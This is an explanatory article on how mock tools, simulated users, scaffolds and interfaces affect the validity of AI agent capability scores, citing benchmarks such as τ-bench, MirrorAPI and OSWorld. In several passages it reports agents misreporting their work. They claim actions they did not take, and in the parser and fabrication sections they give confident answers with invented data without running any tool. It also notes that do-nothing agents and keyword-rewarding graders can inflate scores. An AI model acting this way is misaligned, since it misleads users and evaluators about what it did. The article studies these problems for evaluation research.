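# Validity of AI capability evaluations run with substitute tools, interfaces and scaffolds

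## What is measured when tools and scaffolds are substitutes

An AI capability evaluation tests how well an AI system does a given kind of task. For a chatbot, the test can be a list of questions with an answer key. An AI agent, a language model that acts through software over many steps, also needs something to act on, such as a shop's order records, a web browser or a company's network. Evaluators usually build a stand-in for the real one, run the agent against it, and report the share of tasks the agent completed. Regulators and buyers may rely on that figure. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measurement to Meaning* that Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act refers to benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk.

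A substitute is any tool, interface, scaffold, user or environment that evaluators use in place of the one in the field. The scaffold is the software around a model that builds its context, passes on its tool calls and controls when to retry or stop; many sources call it a harness. Field performance is how often the system succeeds at the same kind of task with the real tools, users and conditions of its intended use.

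### One run of a refund agent

Suppose an online shop wants an agent to handle returns. A customer, Mei Davis, asks to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop accepts only one return or one exchange per delivered order, so she cannot do both. In that case, she wants the option that saves her the most money, and she wants to be told both amounts. The correct outcome is a refund of 54.04 for the bottle and no other change to the records.

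This case comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark whose retail half has 500 invented users, 1,000 orders and 115 tasks. The paper's scores are now out of date, but *Counsel* (2026), a dataset for evaluating evaluation methods, uses the same 115 tasks.

The run starts with the scaffold, which assembles everything the model will read: the shop's policy, the names and descriptions of the tools, and the conversation so far. The evaluator's scaffold may be a substitute for the shop's own. The shop's might fetch only the policy paragraphs that look relevant, or condense long chats, while the evaluator's simpler one includes the whole policy every time. The customer can also be a substitute. In τ-bench, a language model plays Mei Davis from a written instruction that describes her as in debt, sad and very brief.

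The model, which is normally the only real part of the setup, then outputs an action as text, either a reply to the customer or a tool call. In this example, the call contains the name of the return function, an order number, an item number and a card.

The interface, the form in which a model sees its environment and issues actions, then turns the model's text into an operation. τ-bench accepts function calls. If a shop handled returns only through a web page, a deployed agent would have to read screenshots and click, and the function call would be a substitute for the page.

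τ-bench uses mock tools, which are programs that respond in place of the real service. A Python function edits a database file and returns a message, and the same call on the same data always gives the same result. The code enforces some of the shop's rules (a card missing from the customer's profile produces an error), but the agent has to follow others without that check. A mock tool can also be a language model that makes up the reply. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a simulator for customer-service agents that has no database. Instead, a simulated persona with a partial record of the case answers each call in the real tool's format.

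The scaffold adds the answer to the context, and the loop repeats until the customer has finished or the conversation reaches a turn limit. The limit is also a substitute if the shop would allow a different number of turns.

The last substitute is τ-bench's grader, which stands in for the shop's own opinion of how the agent handled the case. The agent passes only if the final database matches the single correct end state and its replies include the two amounts, 54.04 and 41.64. Yao and colleagues concede that passing might be "necessary but not sufficient". For example, an agent could file the return without first asking the customer to confirm it, which would break the policy but leave the database in the same state.

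The choice of grader can change a score substantially. Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, ran 17 models through 500 support scenarios with mock tools. A rule-based check passed GPT-5.4 in 90.6% of conversations. Five language models judging the same transcripts passed it in 33.8% to 58.6%, depending on the judge. The rule-based check tested only whether the agent had called the required tools, recovered from calls to tools it did not have, and reached an end. The judges also considered whether it had followed the workflow and whether it claimed to have done things it had not.

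### Why evaluators accept stand-ins

Live tools are hard to test on. Laskar and colleagues, most of whom work at a customer-support software company, built mock versions of 281 production tools because the live ones impose rate limits, often have no isolated test environment and could let a test change real customer data unintentionally. *ClawsBench* (2026) cites the risk of irreversible errors as a reason for replicating Gmail, Slack and three other office services, and *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) runs its own refund agent on local mock servers for similar reasons. For websites, *SentinelBench* (2026) adds that test traffic could strain a live site, cost its owner money and conflict with its terms of service. Real test users are slow and expensive, as Caban (2026) acknowledges in *Measurement Without Validity* while criticising simulated ones.

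The ability to repeat runs is probably the most important benefit of substitutes for measurement. To ensure that each instruction allowed only one correct outcome, Yao and colleagues ran every retail task more than 40 times, for a total of over 4,600 conversations. Each conversation had to start from the same records, which would be impossible in a shop with real customers. *SentinelBench*, which tests agents that wait and watch for events, needs those events to happen on a schedule, and events on live platforms don't follow one.

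The drawback of this control is simplification. Yao and colleagues aimed for the simplest possible databases and policies, partly to make the tasks easier to annotate. The rule allowing one return per order, which decides Mei Davis's case, is there for the same reason, whether or not real shops have such a rule.

### Three claims from one score

Say the refund agent passes 92 of the 115 tasks, or 80%. People could use that number to support a claim about the system (one model with one scaffold), the model, or field performance.

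The system claim is only that this model, in this scaffold, completes about 80% of tasks of this kind in this mock shop. The score supports that claim if the grader grades correctly.

A claim about a model needs more support than a claim about the model running in one particular scaffold. Suppose a model scores only 60% because it writes order numbers in a format that the evaluator's scaffold rejects, and would score 85% with a scaffold that repaired those calls. The 60% is correct for the system tested but a poor guide to whether the model is better than another. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, therefore treat a model's fit with a particular scaffold as signal for someone choosing a system to deploy and as error for someone ranking models. They found rankings of fixed systems much more reliable than rankings of models. *Log analysis is necessary for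 credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a token budget, which caps how much text the model may process. A cap that stops an agent early undermines a measurement of its general ability to carry out cyberattacks. In a test of one fixed configuration, the cap is part of what is being tested, and the uncertainty is about whether the result holds elsewhere.

Agents in the field face different customers, tools and ways to fail from those in a benchmark. *The Illusion of Evaluation* (2026) lists τ-bench among benchmarks whose simulated users, tools, permissions and policies need not match a target product, and calls for evidence that they do. A model might score 80% on a benchmark under every scaffold tried, which would be good support for a claim about the model, yet a shop's deployed agent could still fail half its cases because real customers misremember their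 order numbers. Conversely, a shop that scores its agent on live tickets learns how the agent performs in the field, but almost nothing about whether the model would beat a rival in someone else's scaffold.

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that how much evidence a claim needs depends on whether it is about a criterion, which can be measured directly, or a construct, an abstract ability that can only be inferred. Success in the mock shop is a criterion, and the evaluator has measured it. Success in the real shop is a different criterion, so a claim about it needs evidence that the mock score predicts it, a property psychologists call criterion validity. "Skill at using tools" is a construct, so a claim about it needs evidence that the score tracks that skill rather than, say, familiarity with one function-call format. Developers do make claims about the construct. Salaudeen and colleagues reproduce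 a 2024 announcement in which Anthropic offered τ-bench as its measure of agentic tool use.

### Validity and reliability

On the claim-by-claim view, validity belongs to the inference someone draws from a test. Salaudeen and colleagues quote the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who wrote in 1955: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." Salaudeen and colleagues attribute to Borsboom and colleagues the rival view that a test is valid if and only if it measures what it purports to measure, whatever people do with the result. The rival view is cleaner as theory, but the claim-by-claim view is more useful here because evaluators reuse a substitute such as a mock shop for purposes its builders never had in mind.

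Reliability is the degree to which repeating a measurement under comparable conditions gives the same score or ranking. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the capability that people take it to measure. A score can be reliable without having construct validity. For example, when the policy forbids a refund and the task asks for no particular information, the correct end state is the untouched database, so an agent that does nothing passes every time. Caban cites a review of ten agent benchmarks that found do-nothing agents passed 38% of airline booking tasks. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) documents a subtler problem that rerunning the test would not expose. In one published benchmark, a mock tool reports a write that never took place, and the grader accepts the report as evidence.

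An evaluation can also have construct validity without being very reliable. A careful human reviewer who reads the transcripts of twenty refund cases, each run once, is judging the right thing, but the agent might act differently on a second run. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single attempt, and the chance that it would solve a task on all of eight attempts was about 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time. So GPT-4o solved some tasks almost every time and others only about half the time, and the score from a single run of twenty cases depends partly on chance in the less predictable tasks.

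External validity is the degree to which a result holds under conditions other than those of the test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) follows an older definition that divides these conditions into persons, settings, treatments and outcomes, and it advises readers to treat a single study as evidence about one configuration. A score from a well-graded refund test may have construct validity for returns under the one-return rule but lack external validity if the same agent fails at a shop that offers partial refunds and store credit.

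*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) defines ecological validity as the part of external validity that concerns real-world settings, and calls it a judgment rather than a computed statistic. Suppose the refund agent still scores 80% across three mock shops with different policies and with two different simulated customers. The result has external validity over those variations, but the tests don't show ecological validity because they involved no real customers or payments.

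Realism does not guarantee construct validity either. A shop might score its live agent by the share of tickets that customers never reopen. Frustrating customers until they gave up would then raise the score, just as correct refunds would. It therefore helps to judge realism and construct validity separately, as the rubric in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) does. One of its examples of insufficient evidence is a test of "autonomous replication" made up of isolated subtasks, with no end-to-end run.

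### Substitution error and its four sources

Substitution error expresses the effect of the stand-in as a number, on the same tasks:

substitution error = success rate with the substitute − success rate with the real thing

If the refund agent passes 80% of cases against the mock database and 65% against the live service, the error is +15 percentage points, an overestimate. The error could also be negative. For example, if only the live service lets the agent search orders by customer name, the agent might pass 70% of cases on the mock and 78% live, an error of −8 points.

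*The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) borrows a definition of the same form from robotics, where engineers have long seen controllers perform worse outside the simulator than in it. It defines the gap as G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π), where π is the agent's policy (its way of choosing actions) and ψ_s and ψ_r are the same metric in simulation and in reality. Because the gap depends on the policy, an evaluator cannot measure it on last year's model and subtract it from this year's score. The metric must also be the same on both sides. If a rule grades the mock runs and human reviewers grade the live ones, the difference combines the effect of the tool with the effect of the grader, which was at least 32 points for GPT-5.4 in Laskar and colleagues' results. A handful of paired runs (the same model attempting the same task once with each version) can also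 show a difference by chance when none exists.

Liu and colleagues trace the gap to the elements of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent that observes, acts, changes the state of its surroundings and receives a reward. For the refund agent the four differences might look like this:

| Difference | Mock shop | Real shop |
|---|---|---|
| Observation: what the agent reads | Customers write correct English | Some write in Chinese, or mistype |
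| Action: what the agent can do | Fifteen tools with distinct names | Two servers each offer a tool called "refund" |
| Transition: what follows an action | The refund goes through at once | The payment service times out |
| Reward: what counts as success | The database ends up right | Speed and cost count too |

A test environment can differ from deployment in what the model observes, such as the language customers use. In a study of multilingual tool calling, GPT-5's error rate was 13.5% with English instructions and 28.5% with Chinese ones. Models often understood the request and picked the right tool, but filled in the parameters in the customer's language where the tool expected English. A mock shop with only English-speaking customers would not reveal these errors.

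*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested changes to observation, action, transition and reward on 21 models, nearly all of them open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. It added 22 kinds of disturbance to 199 single-turn tool-use tasks. Typos and paraphrases (observation) lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. Extra tools that were easy to confuse (action) mostly lowered it by 10 to 20 points, failed first calls (transition) by about 30, and the changes classed as reward by about 40.

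Zhou and colleagues made the first tool call fail in every transition test, so these drops in score are not substitution errors. If real calls failed 2% of the time, a task with one call would lose about 0.6 points on average. A task with ten calls would have an 18% chance of at least one failure and would lose perhaps 5 or 6 points on average. Estimating the error from the drop therefore requires knowing how often the disturbance occurs in real use.

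The disturbances behind the reward figure are misleading tool names and descriptions, such as a distractor whose name suggests a cheap option but whose description lists a higher cost. The agent reads these, so they could equally be classed as observation disturbances, and the 40 points are weak evidence of what happens when a grader omits something the shop cares about.

Such an omission can arise in the scoring of failed calls. In Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, a model earns full credit if it repeats the correct call after a timeout and none if it asks the user to try again later. That is sensible for looking up an order, but when a refund call times out, the payment may have gone through with only the confirmation lost. A second call may then pay the customer twice.

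In that example, the transition, the message the agent reads and the outcome the shop cares about all change together. Liu and colleagues allow for such overlap by counting the knock-on effects of observation, action and transition differences among the causes of a reward gap. An evaluator can use the four headings to look for causes, but should not expect to split a 15-point error into four parts that add up to 15. A total error near zero does not prove that the mock is faithful either, because a database that never times out but lacks the name search can raise the agent's score on some tasks and lower it on as many others.

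## When a mock tool can replace the real one

A mock tool has to return responses to an agent's calls in a form the agent can use. Evaluators produce these responses in five main ways, which differ in where the data comes from and whether one call can affect the next.

### Five ways to build a mock tool

The simplest mock gives the same reply whatever the agent sends. A refund function that always returns "refund issued" is enough to check whether the agent calls it, but it will also accept an order number that does not exist. Fixed replies are more useful for imitating broken tools. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) replaced the responses of up to half of the working tools in a benchmark with a single message saying the tool had found nothing useful, and the agents' scores fell considerably.

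A mock tool can also replay stored replies from the real one. Guo and colleagues did this because an earlier benchmark, ToolBench, depended on thousands of public online APIs (sets of calls through which one program uses another). When they checked those APIs, only 44.4% of calls still worked. They stored 164,980 replies and looked up each one by the tool, the API and the exact arguments, so a call with "NYC" doesn't match a stored call with "New York". Stored replies also don't change when the agent acts, so after it files a return, a replayed order record still shows the order as delivered.

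A deterministic simulator computes its reply from the arguments of the call. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) used a weather tool that seeds a random number generator with the arguments, so a given city and date always produce the same invented temperature. The evaluator can therefore work out afterwards what the agent should have seen. When Gurram reran 10,396 logged calls, the simulator returned the same replies except for the run dates in forecasts.

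A stateful replica keeps records that the agent's calls can change, as τ-bench's shop does. *ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests personal-assistant agents on replicas of services such as email, calendars and stock control. Each replica holds a small database in memory and logs every call, so an agent gets no credit for an email it only claimed to have sent.

Programmers usually write such replicas by hand. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) automated much of this work in *MCP-Persona* for apps such as Slack, Instagram and Lark, a workplace messaging and calendar app. Annotators first wrote valid calls and ran them on the live services from test accounts. A language model then produced faulty variants with a missing field, a wrong data type, an out-of-range number or contradictory values. The researchers ran those on the live services too. The language model used the real replies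 to write a Python program for each tool that reproduces both the successes and the rejections.

Finally, a language model can invent each reply as the call comes in. StableToolBench does this when it has no stored reply and the real API is down. GPT-4 Turbo writes a reply based on the API's documentation and up to five real examples, and the system stores it for next time. In *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, MirrorAPI, on 95,272 requests and replies from more than 7,400 APIs. Such a model can imitate a service that nobody has time to code. However, MirrorAPI works only from the current request and the documentation, so if an agent deletes a meeting and then lists the calendar, the meeting may reappear.

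### Four senses of fidelity

People who call a mock "high-fidelity" may mean any of four things:

- **Replies look real.** A reader could not easily tell the mock's replies from the service's.
- **State changes match.** After the same calls, the mock and the service hold the same records.
- **Success rates match.** An agent completes the same share of tasks on both, so the substitution error is close to zero.
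- **Rankings match.** The models that do better on the mock also do better on the real service.

If each model's success rate is the same on the mock and the real tool, the rankings match too, but rankings can also match when success rates differ. If two models score 80% and 70% on the mock and 65% and 55% on the live service, the mock overstates both by 15 points but still ranks them correctly. If they score 80% and 78% on the mock but 60% and 66% on the live service, an evaluator who relies on the mock will pick the worse model.

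A mock can fully replace the real tool in one of the other two senses and fail to in the other. Imagine that a language model simulates the order database in Mei Davis's case but has no records to work from. The agent looks up her order and gets back a plausible entry with her name, an address and a water bottle priced at 45.99. The agent tells her the refund is 45.99, but the correct amount is 54.04. A grader that checks for 54.04 fails the agent because of the mock's mistake, while a grader that reads only the transcript would pass it.

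A mock tool can return false data without causing a problem if the same call always returns the same data and the grader treats that data as correct. Gurram's temperatures meet both conditions, so an agent that reports the invented temperature for Mumbai has done what the task required. The invented order record causes a problem because the grader has different data, and the problem would be worse if the price changed from one call to the next.

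A crude mock might respond with only a 1 when it accepts a change and a 0 when it rejects one, but apply the shop's rules correctly and keep accurate records. An agent that makes no mistakes can handle a customer's return as well on this mock as on the real system. An agent that tries to refund a card missing from the customer's profile gets only a 0, whereas the real service might give the reason. The crude mock therefore tends to understate success, especially for agents that are good at correcting themselves, and this could change the rankings. It is still the better of the two mocks for a test graded on the final records.

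Some of the early evidence concerned whether simulated tool outputs look real. In 2024, Guo and colleagues ran a human "Turing test" on StableToolBench's simulated APIs. An order record can look real to a person even if no such order exists, so this kind of test cannot show whether a simulated API changes state as the real one does, or whether success rates are the same with both.

The MirrorAPI results show that a plausible reply can be quite unlike the real one. For 200 successful calls to APIs outside the training data, GPT-4o rated how well each simulated reply fitted the documentation and the request, on a scale of 1 to 10. OpenAI's o1-preview, which was not specially trained to simulate APIs, averaged 7.67, and MirrorAPI averaged 6.86. Guo and colleagues also compared the simulated replies with the APIs' real replies using BLEU, a 0–100 measure of overlap in short word sequences. MirrorAPI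 scored 35.6 and o1-preview scored 19.2.

The difference was far larger for calls that the real APIs had rejected, where o1-preview's overlap was 8.4 and MirrorAPI's was 89.9. A simulator that answers an invalid call as though it were valid can inflate capability scores, because the agent can continue after a mistake that would have stopped it with the real tool.

### The argument that a good mock is enough

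Li and colleagues argue that mock services are a sufficient proxy for real ones. Their main argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The mock has the same contract as the real service, meaning the same addresses, parameters and reply structure.
2. The skills an agent needs, such as choosing a tool, filling in its parameters and recovering from errors, depend on the interface and not on how the server works internally.
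3. The grader makes few errors, so a low score reflects a failure by the agent.
4. Therefore a score on the mock is a sufficient proxy for tool use on the real service.

For example, they hold that an agent that correctly calls the mock Gmail's send function has shown the same capability as it would on Gmail itself. They name authentication and changes to real APIs over time (schema drift) as the main remaining gaps, and say that neither affects core tool-use skills. They are more cautious when discussing limitations, where they add varying rate limits and replies that depend on real history, such as a mailbox in use for years, and warn that a high-scoring agent may still fail on real services.

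Five common differences between mocks and real services put pressure on the premises in different ways:

| Difference | Same contract? | Skill fixed by the interface? | Few grading errors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Not if the agent itself must log in | The agent may need to spot an expired login and ask the user | On a blocked task, the right outcome may be a report to the user |
| Schema drift | Only until the service next changes | The agent must notice that documentation and replies disagree | A check written for the old version can fail a correct new call |
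| Latency | Usually yes, as timing is rarely part of it | The agent must choose between waiting, retrying and checking | A duplicate payment can count as a recovery |
| Data volume | Yes | The agent must search and filter | A second customer with the same name can make the answer key wrong |
| Error messages | Not if codes or wording differ | Clear messages make recovery easier | An overly strict mock turns acceptable calls into failures |

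#### Whether the contract is the same

Li and colleagues' design makes it doubtful that their mock services have the same contracts as the real ones. When their system needs a new service, it asks a language model for a "simplified" server with four to seven functions, all of which use POST, the web request type normally meant for submitting data. Their to-do service uses POST even to list tasks. Most of the agents they tested never see this, because the scaffold presents each function as a named tool. Three of the scaffolds, however, give the agent written examples of the web requests, which show the difference.

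The small number of functions affects every agent, since extra tools can make the choice harder, as they did in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-5's execution accuracy was 29% when it could choose from all 140 tools in the benchmark and 46% when it saw only those from the apps the task needed. However, two of the other four models did slightly worse with the shorter list.

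A builder who tries to copy the contract may still get it wrong, because documentation leaves out many of the rules a service enforces. Wang and colleagues measured this by replaying 50 real calls to Lark's 14 tools, 25 that the real server had accepted and 25 that it had rejected. Before each replay, they restored the records to their state at the time of the call, so that a missing contact could not cause a false mismatch. They then sent the same arguments to two simulators, and a language model judged whether each reply amounted to a success.

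The simulator based only on documentation agreed with the real server on 29 of the 50 calls, or 58%. It rejected 13 of the 25 valid calls and accepted 8 of the 25 invalid ones. The programs based on observed behaviour agreed on 47, or 94%. They rejected two valid calls and accepted one invalid one. With a sample of 50, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be between about 84% and 98%.

The replay compared single replies, but small error rates can add up over a task. If each valid call had a 92% chance of acceptance, as in this sample, an agent making ten valid calls would avoid a false rejection only 43% of the time. That calculation assumes independent errors, which is unlikely because a badly coded rule would reject the same kind of call every time, making some tasks impossible and leaving others unaffected. Agents can also try another way after a rejection. The replay is good evidence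 that a mock built from observed calls is better than one built from documentation, but it doesn't measure how far task success on the simulated Lark differs from task success on the real one.

#### Whether the interface fixes the skill

The second premise is partly right. An agent can respond only to what comes back through the interface, so if two servers always returned the same replies at the same speed, differences in their internal code would not matter. But a contract specifies only the form of a reply, not how many records come back, how long they take to arrive or how often the call fails, and changes in these can make a task much harder.

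A mock tool can make a task easier by holding less data than the real one. In one of Li and colleagues' sample tasks, the agent must find the week's meetings with outside guests, look up the guests and email them a reminder. The mock accounts contain six events, six contacts and two emails, so the agent can read everything. On an account with thousands of contacts, an agent using the same functions would have to search, page through results and tell apart people with similar names.

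Wang and colleagues observed that agents lost track of their original instructions as long replies accumulated. They also added five unrelated paragraphs of 40 to 100 words each to the context of five models, which had no consistent effect on the models' scores. A working mailbox contains far more text, so this experiment provides little evidence about the effect of real data volumes.

Li and colleagues try to imitate unreliable services by disturbing 25% of mock calls at random. Of those, 35% get a rate-limit error, 35% get a server error and 30% succeed after a delay of two to four seconds. Real rate limits usually depend on the agent's behaviour, so an agent that slows down will stop hitting them, but slowing down makes no difference in the mock.

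The recovery score is also weak. An agent is counted as recovering if it successfully repeats the same action within the next five log entries, which is the wrong test for a payment that may already have gone through. In the published results, all eight models and all nine scaffolds scored 100% on recovery, so the score did not distinguish between agents. These perfect scores are also hard to reconcile with the five failures to retry that Li and colleagues found when they inspected low-scoring runs by hand.

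A mock tool can leave out authentication with little loss of validity if the agent never handles logins in deployment. Many deployed scaffolds hold the login token themselves, and Wang and colleagues did the same for their live test accounts. Authentication does matter when tokens expire in the middle of a task, or when the agent has to recognise that it lacks permission and ask someone for it.

Schema drift is harder to dismiss. The 55.6% of ToolBench calls that no longer worked include failures from missing permissions and network faults, so the figure doesn't measure drift alone. But Wang and colleagues found that some of the public instruction files users share to help agents operate particular apps described inputs and outputs that no longer matched the current API. In a frozen mock, the documentation can match the tool indefinitely, so the agent never has to work out which is correct.

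A trained simulator can be too tidy in the same way. Guo and colleagues removed real replies that contradicted the documentation from MirrorAPI's training data. They also removed most failed calls, keeping about 10,000 with faulty parameters. Both choices make sense for teaching a simulator to follow documentation, but they remove some of the confusing behaviour that agents meet on real services.

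#### Whether grading errors are small

To support the third premise, Li and colleagues inspected all 52 runs in which an agent made at least ten tool calls but scored under 0.4. They found no valid alternative solutions that the grader had wrongly marked down. In 43 of the runs, the agent had used a wrong parameter name and the mock had rejected the call.

Those 43 cases failed on the mock but might not fail in the field, because the real service might ignore the unknown parameter or return a message with the correct name. The premise about grading therefore depends on the premise about contracts. If the mock rejects calls that the real service would handle differently, even a perfectly accurate grader can count failures that would not occur in the field.

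Zero errors in 52 runs is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 6% among runs of this kind, and the search excluded agents that found an unusual solution in fewer than ten calls. More importantly, the search covered only undeserved low scores. One of the sample tasks, restoring a damaged database, shows how an agent could get an undeserved high score. It awards 40% of the completion score for repeating four words from the task description ("WAL", "journal", "recovery" and "integrity") and 5% for the existence of the restored database file.

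Grading errors in simulated environments can be much more common than the 52 runs suggest. Gurram audited a different benchmark and found that the sequence of calls stored as the correct answer contradicted the user's request in 360 of 945 tasks.

As further support, Li and colleagues report that scores on their full set of 1,040 tasks and on a smaller set of 104 differ by less than 2% for every model and scaffold. But their published scores show larger differences. MiniMax M2.5 scored 43.6 on the full set and 51.4 on the small one, while MiniMax M2.7 scored 49.4 and 44.9, so the order of the two models reversed. Even close agreement would have added little support, because both sets use the same mock services and would share any error those services introduce.

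A mock can replace the real service for testing whether an agent chooses the right tools and fills in their parameters correctly, as long as the deployed scaffold handles logins, the service rarely changes, typical accounts are small, and the builders have checked the mock's rejections against the real service's. A company's internal booking system might meet all of these conditions, but a customer's ten-year-old mailbox would not.

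### Task results on mock and real tools

The most direct way to check whether a mock tool can replace the real one is to give agents the same tasks with each. In the MirrorAPI paper, Guo and colleagues had GPT-4o write requests that each needed a few working APIs, then removed unsolvable requests and any that involved a broken API, leaving 158. They ran three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and ToolLLaMA v2, an open model tuned for tool use), each with two problem-solving strategies, in three environments: the real APIs, replies generated by GPT-4o, and replies from MirrorAPI.

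Scores with MirrorAPI were close to those with the real APIs for all six combinations of model and strategy. Scores with GPT-4o's invented replies were much lower, so the substitution error was negative. This is likely because replies generated from documentation alone often lacked the information the request needed.

This is the strongest evidence here that a language-model mock can match real success rates, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers removed requests with broken APIs, which made the comparison fair but also removed one of the main ways real tools differ from simulated ones. They ran each model only once, so the error bars reflect repeated grading and not variation in what the agents did. MirrorAPI had also trained on real replies from nearly all the APIs in its collection. When Guo and colleagues tried it on 200 stored calls from StableToolBench, its overlap with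 the recorded replies was only 27.1, rising to 84.9 after further training on that benchmark's data. Results for a newly simulated service will probably be closer to the lower figure until real examples are available.

Removing tool failures can also change how strategies rank. One of the two strategies follows a single line of reasoning, while the other, depth-first search, lets the model go back after a bad step and try something else. In the 2024 version of StableToolBench, ToolLLaMA v2 solved 33.9% of tasks with a single line of reasoning and 46.6% with depth-first search. In 2025, with a version of MirrorAPI supplying the tool replies, it solved 22.8% and 22.9%, and GPT-4o did slightly better without the search. Guo and colleagues suggest that backtracking lost its advantage because fewer calls failed. The model that graded the answers also changed between the two experiments, so the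 tools may not account for the whole difference. Still, an evaluator using the 2025 results would see little reason to spend extra computation on the search, even if the real tools failed often enough to justify it.

Gurram ran a pilot that measured fabricated tool use rather than task success. Gurram defined fabricated tool use as a confident answer without a single successful tool call. Four OpenAI models attempted the same 80 tasks once with simulated tools and once with a real web search engine, Python interpreter, calculator and file reader.

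Across the 320 pairs, the models fabricated in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% of runs with real tools. Gurram used an equivalence test to check whether the plausible range of the difference lay entirely within 10 percentage points either way, a margin set in advance. The pooled result passed, with a 90% confidence interval of −5.3 to 0.6 points for real minus simulated. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini also passed individually.

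GPT-4.1 failed, with a fabrication rate of 23.8% with simulated tools and 15.0% with real ones (interval for the difference: −15.7 to −2.1 points). The pooled average would not have shown this. The margin was also wide for such an uncommon behaviour, since a fall from 13.8% to about 4% would still have been within it.

Fabricated tool use is not very sensitive to the quality of a mock, because a model that never calls a tool never receives the mock's replies. In 33 pairs of runs, the model fabricated tool use in one run but not the other. In 23 of these pairs, the runs diverged before any tool ran, when the model called a tool in only one of them. Gurram attributes this mostly to ordinary variation between runs. Only one pair differed in how the tool call was executed. The pilot used different tasks from the main experiments, and Gurram does not claim that it validates the main experiments'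 simulated weather, calendar, medical and shopping tools.

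## How the interface changes what a model can show

An agent reaches every tool, mock or real, through an interface, which can distort its capability score in two ways. The interface can add difficulty unrelated to the skill being tested. For example, a bookkeeping agent may work out the right figure for a cell but fail the test because it clicks a few pixels too low and overwrites the cell beneath. The interface can also make the task easier by offering a shortcut that is unavailable in deployment. An agent with a terminal can correct a thousand rows with a short script, but the firm that deploys it may keep its accounts behind a web page that accepts no scripts.

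Added difficulty in the test interface lowers the substitution error and a shortcut raises it, as long as the field interface lacks the same feature. An agent that has to click in deployment will misclick there too, so the points it loses to misclicks in the test reflect its field performance, although they are a poor guide to how well it understands bookkeeping.

### A parser that discarded tool calls

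Gurram's main experiments include a clear case of difficulty that came from the interface. The 13 agents did not use native function calling, the structured format that many models have for requesting a tool. They worked in a text loop, in which a parser (a program that searches the model's output for certain labels) chose what happened next. For a question about the weather in Mumbai, a run should have gone like this:

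1. The model writes a line labelled as an action, which names the weather tool and the city.
2. The parser finds the action, and the scaffold runs the tool and adds the reply to the context.
3. The model reads the temperature and writes a line labelled as its final answer.

However, Gurram's loop did not make the model stop after step 1, because it had no stop sequence, a string of characters that ends the model's output. Some models wrote the action and then, in the same output, a final answer with a made-up temperature. The parser gave priority to the final answer, so the run ended before the tool ran, and the made-up temperature went to the grader. In one experiment, 469 runs by proprietary models contained no executed tool call, and in 462 of them the model had written an action and a final answer together.

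Gemini-2.0-Flash ran no tool in 94% of its 306 gradable baseline runs and scored 5.6%. A much looser grader, which looked for words shared with a reference text, gave the same runs 63.4%. That difference comes from the graders, so it doesn't measure the parser's effect. Gurram's component scores are more informative. They imply that Gemini made all the required calls in 18 runs and got everything else right in 17 of them (94%). Those 18 runs may have been unusually easy, so they don't show that Gemini would have scored 94% with a better parser. But 5.6% is clearly not a fair estimate of what it can do with tools. Gurram did not test Gemini with native function calling, so nobody knows how many points it lost because of the parser.

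Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61% of runs in the text loop and in 93.5% of runs with native function calling. These rates do not measure success, but a run that needs a tool cannot succeed without calling one.

The loop also hid the tools' parameter names. Models had to guess them, and wrote "duration" instead of "duration_minutes". When Gurram showed the parameters, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy rose from 28.2% to 54.5%.

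The 5.6% is a poor guide to field performance as well as to skill. A stop sequence would probably fix most of the problem, and a developer who saw the agent inventing temperatures would presumably add one. Following a format is arguably a skill too, and other models managed it. In the same loop, GPT-4o called a tool in all 50 of its runs, and GPT-4.1-nano did so in 99% of its 200. Failing at it would matter to a company that planned to deploy this exact loop.

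### One task through three interfaces

OSWorld is a benchmark of 361 computer tasks that agents carry out on a virtual machine running Linux. In one task, a spreadsheet is open on the screen, and the agent must fill every blank cell in a block of 30 rows and four columns with the value from the cell above. An evaluator could offer this task through any of three interfaces:

| | Screenshots and clicks | Terminal commands | Function calls |
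|---|---|---|---|
| What the model reads | An image of the sheet | File names, cell values and error messages as text | A list of functions and their replies |
| What it does | Selects cells, types, opens menus | Writes a script that changes the file | Calls a function that sets a cell's value |
| A likely failure | It types in the wrong cell or forgets to save | It edits a file that the open program later overwrites | No function exists for the operation |
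| Extra skill it needs | Reading and pointing at a screen | Programming | Choosing functions and filling in parameters |

When a model works through function calls, whoever writes the functions largely determines how hard the task is. A function that fills every blank cell from the cell above would finish in one call, while a function that sets one cell at a time might need dozens. For phone agents, *ClawGUI* (2026) describes commands as precise and efficient, because one command can replace navigating several layers of menus. But a screen works for any application, however its developers built it, and lets the user watch and step in. The assistant in that project therefore uses commands where it can and the screen everywhere else. If deployed agents mix interfaces like this, testing them through only one means testing with a substitute interface.

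### OSWorld tasks that do not need the screen

The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed OSWorld in 2025 to find out how much of it requires a graphical interface. One reviewer inspected every task and another checked a random sample. They found that about 15% of tasks need only a terminal. In a further 30%, an agent can replace much of the intended clicking with terminal commands and Python scripts. The spreadsheet task belongs to this group because a script can fill the blanks once the agent knows which file is open.

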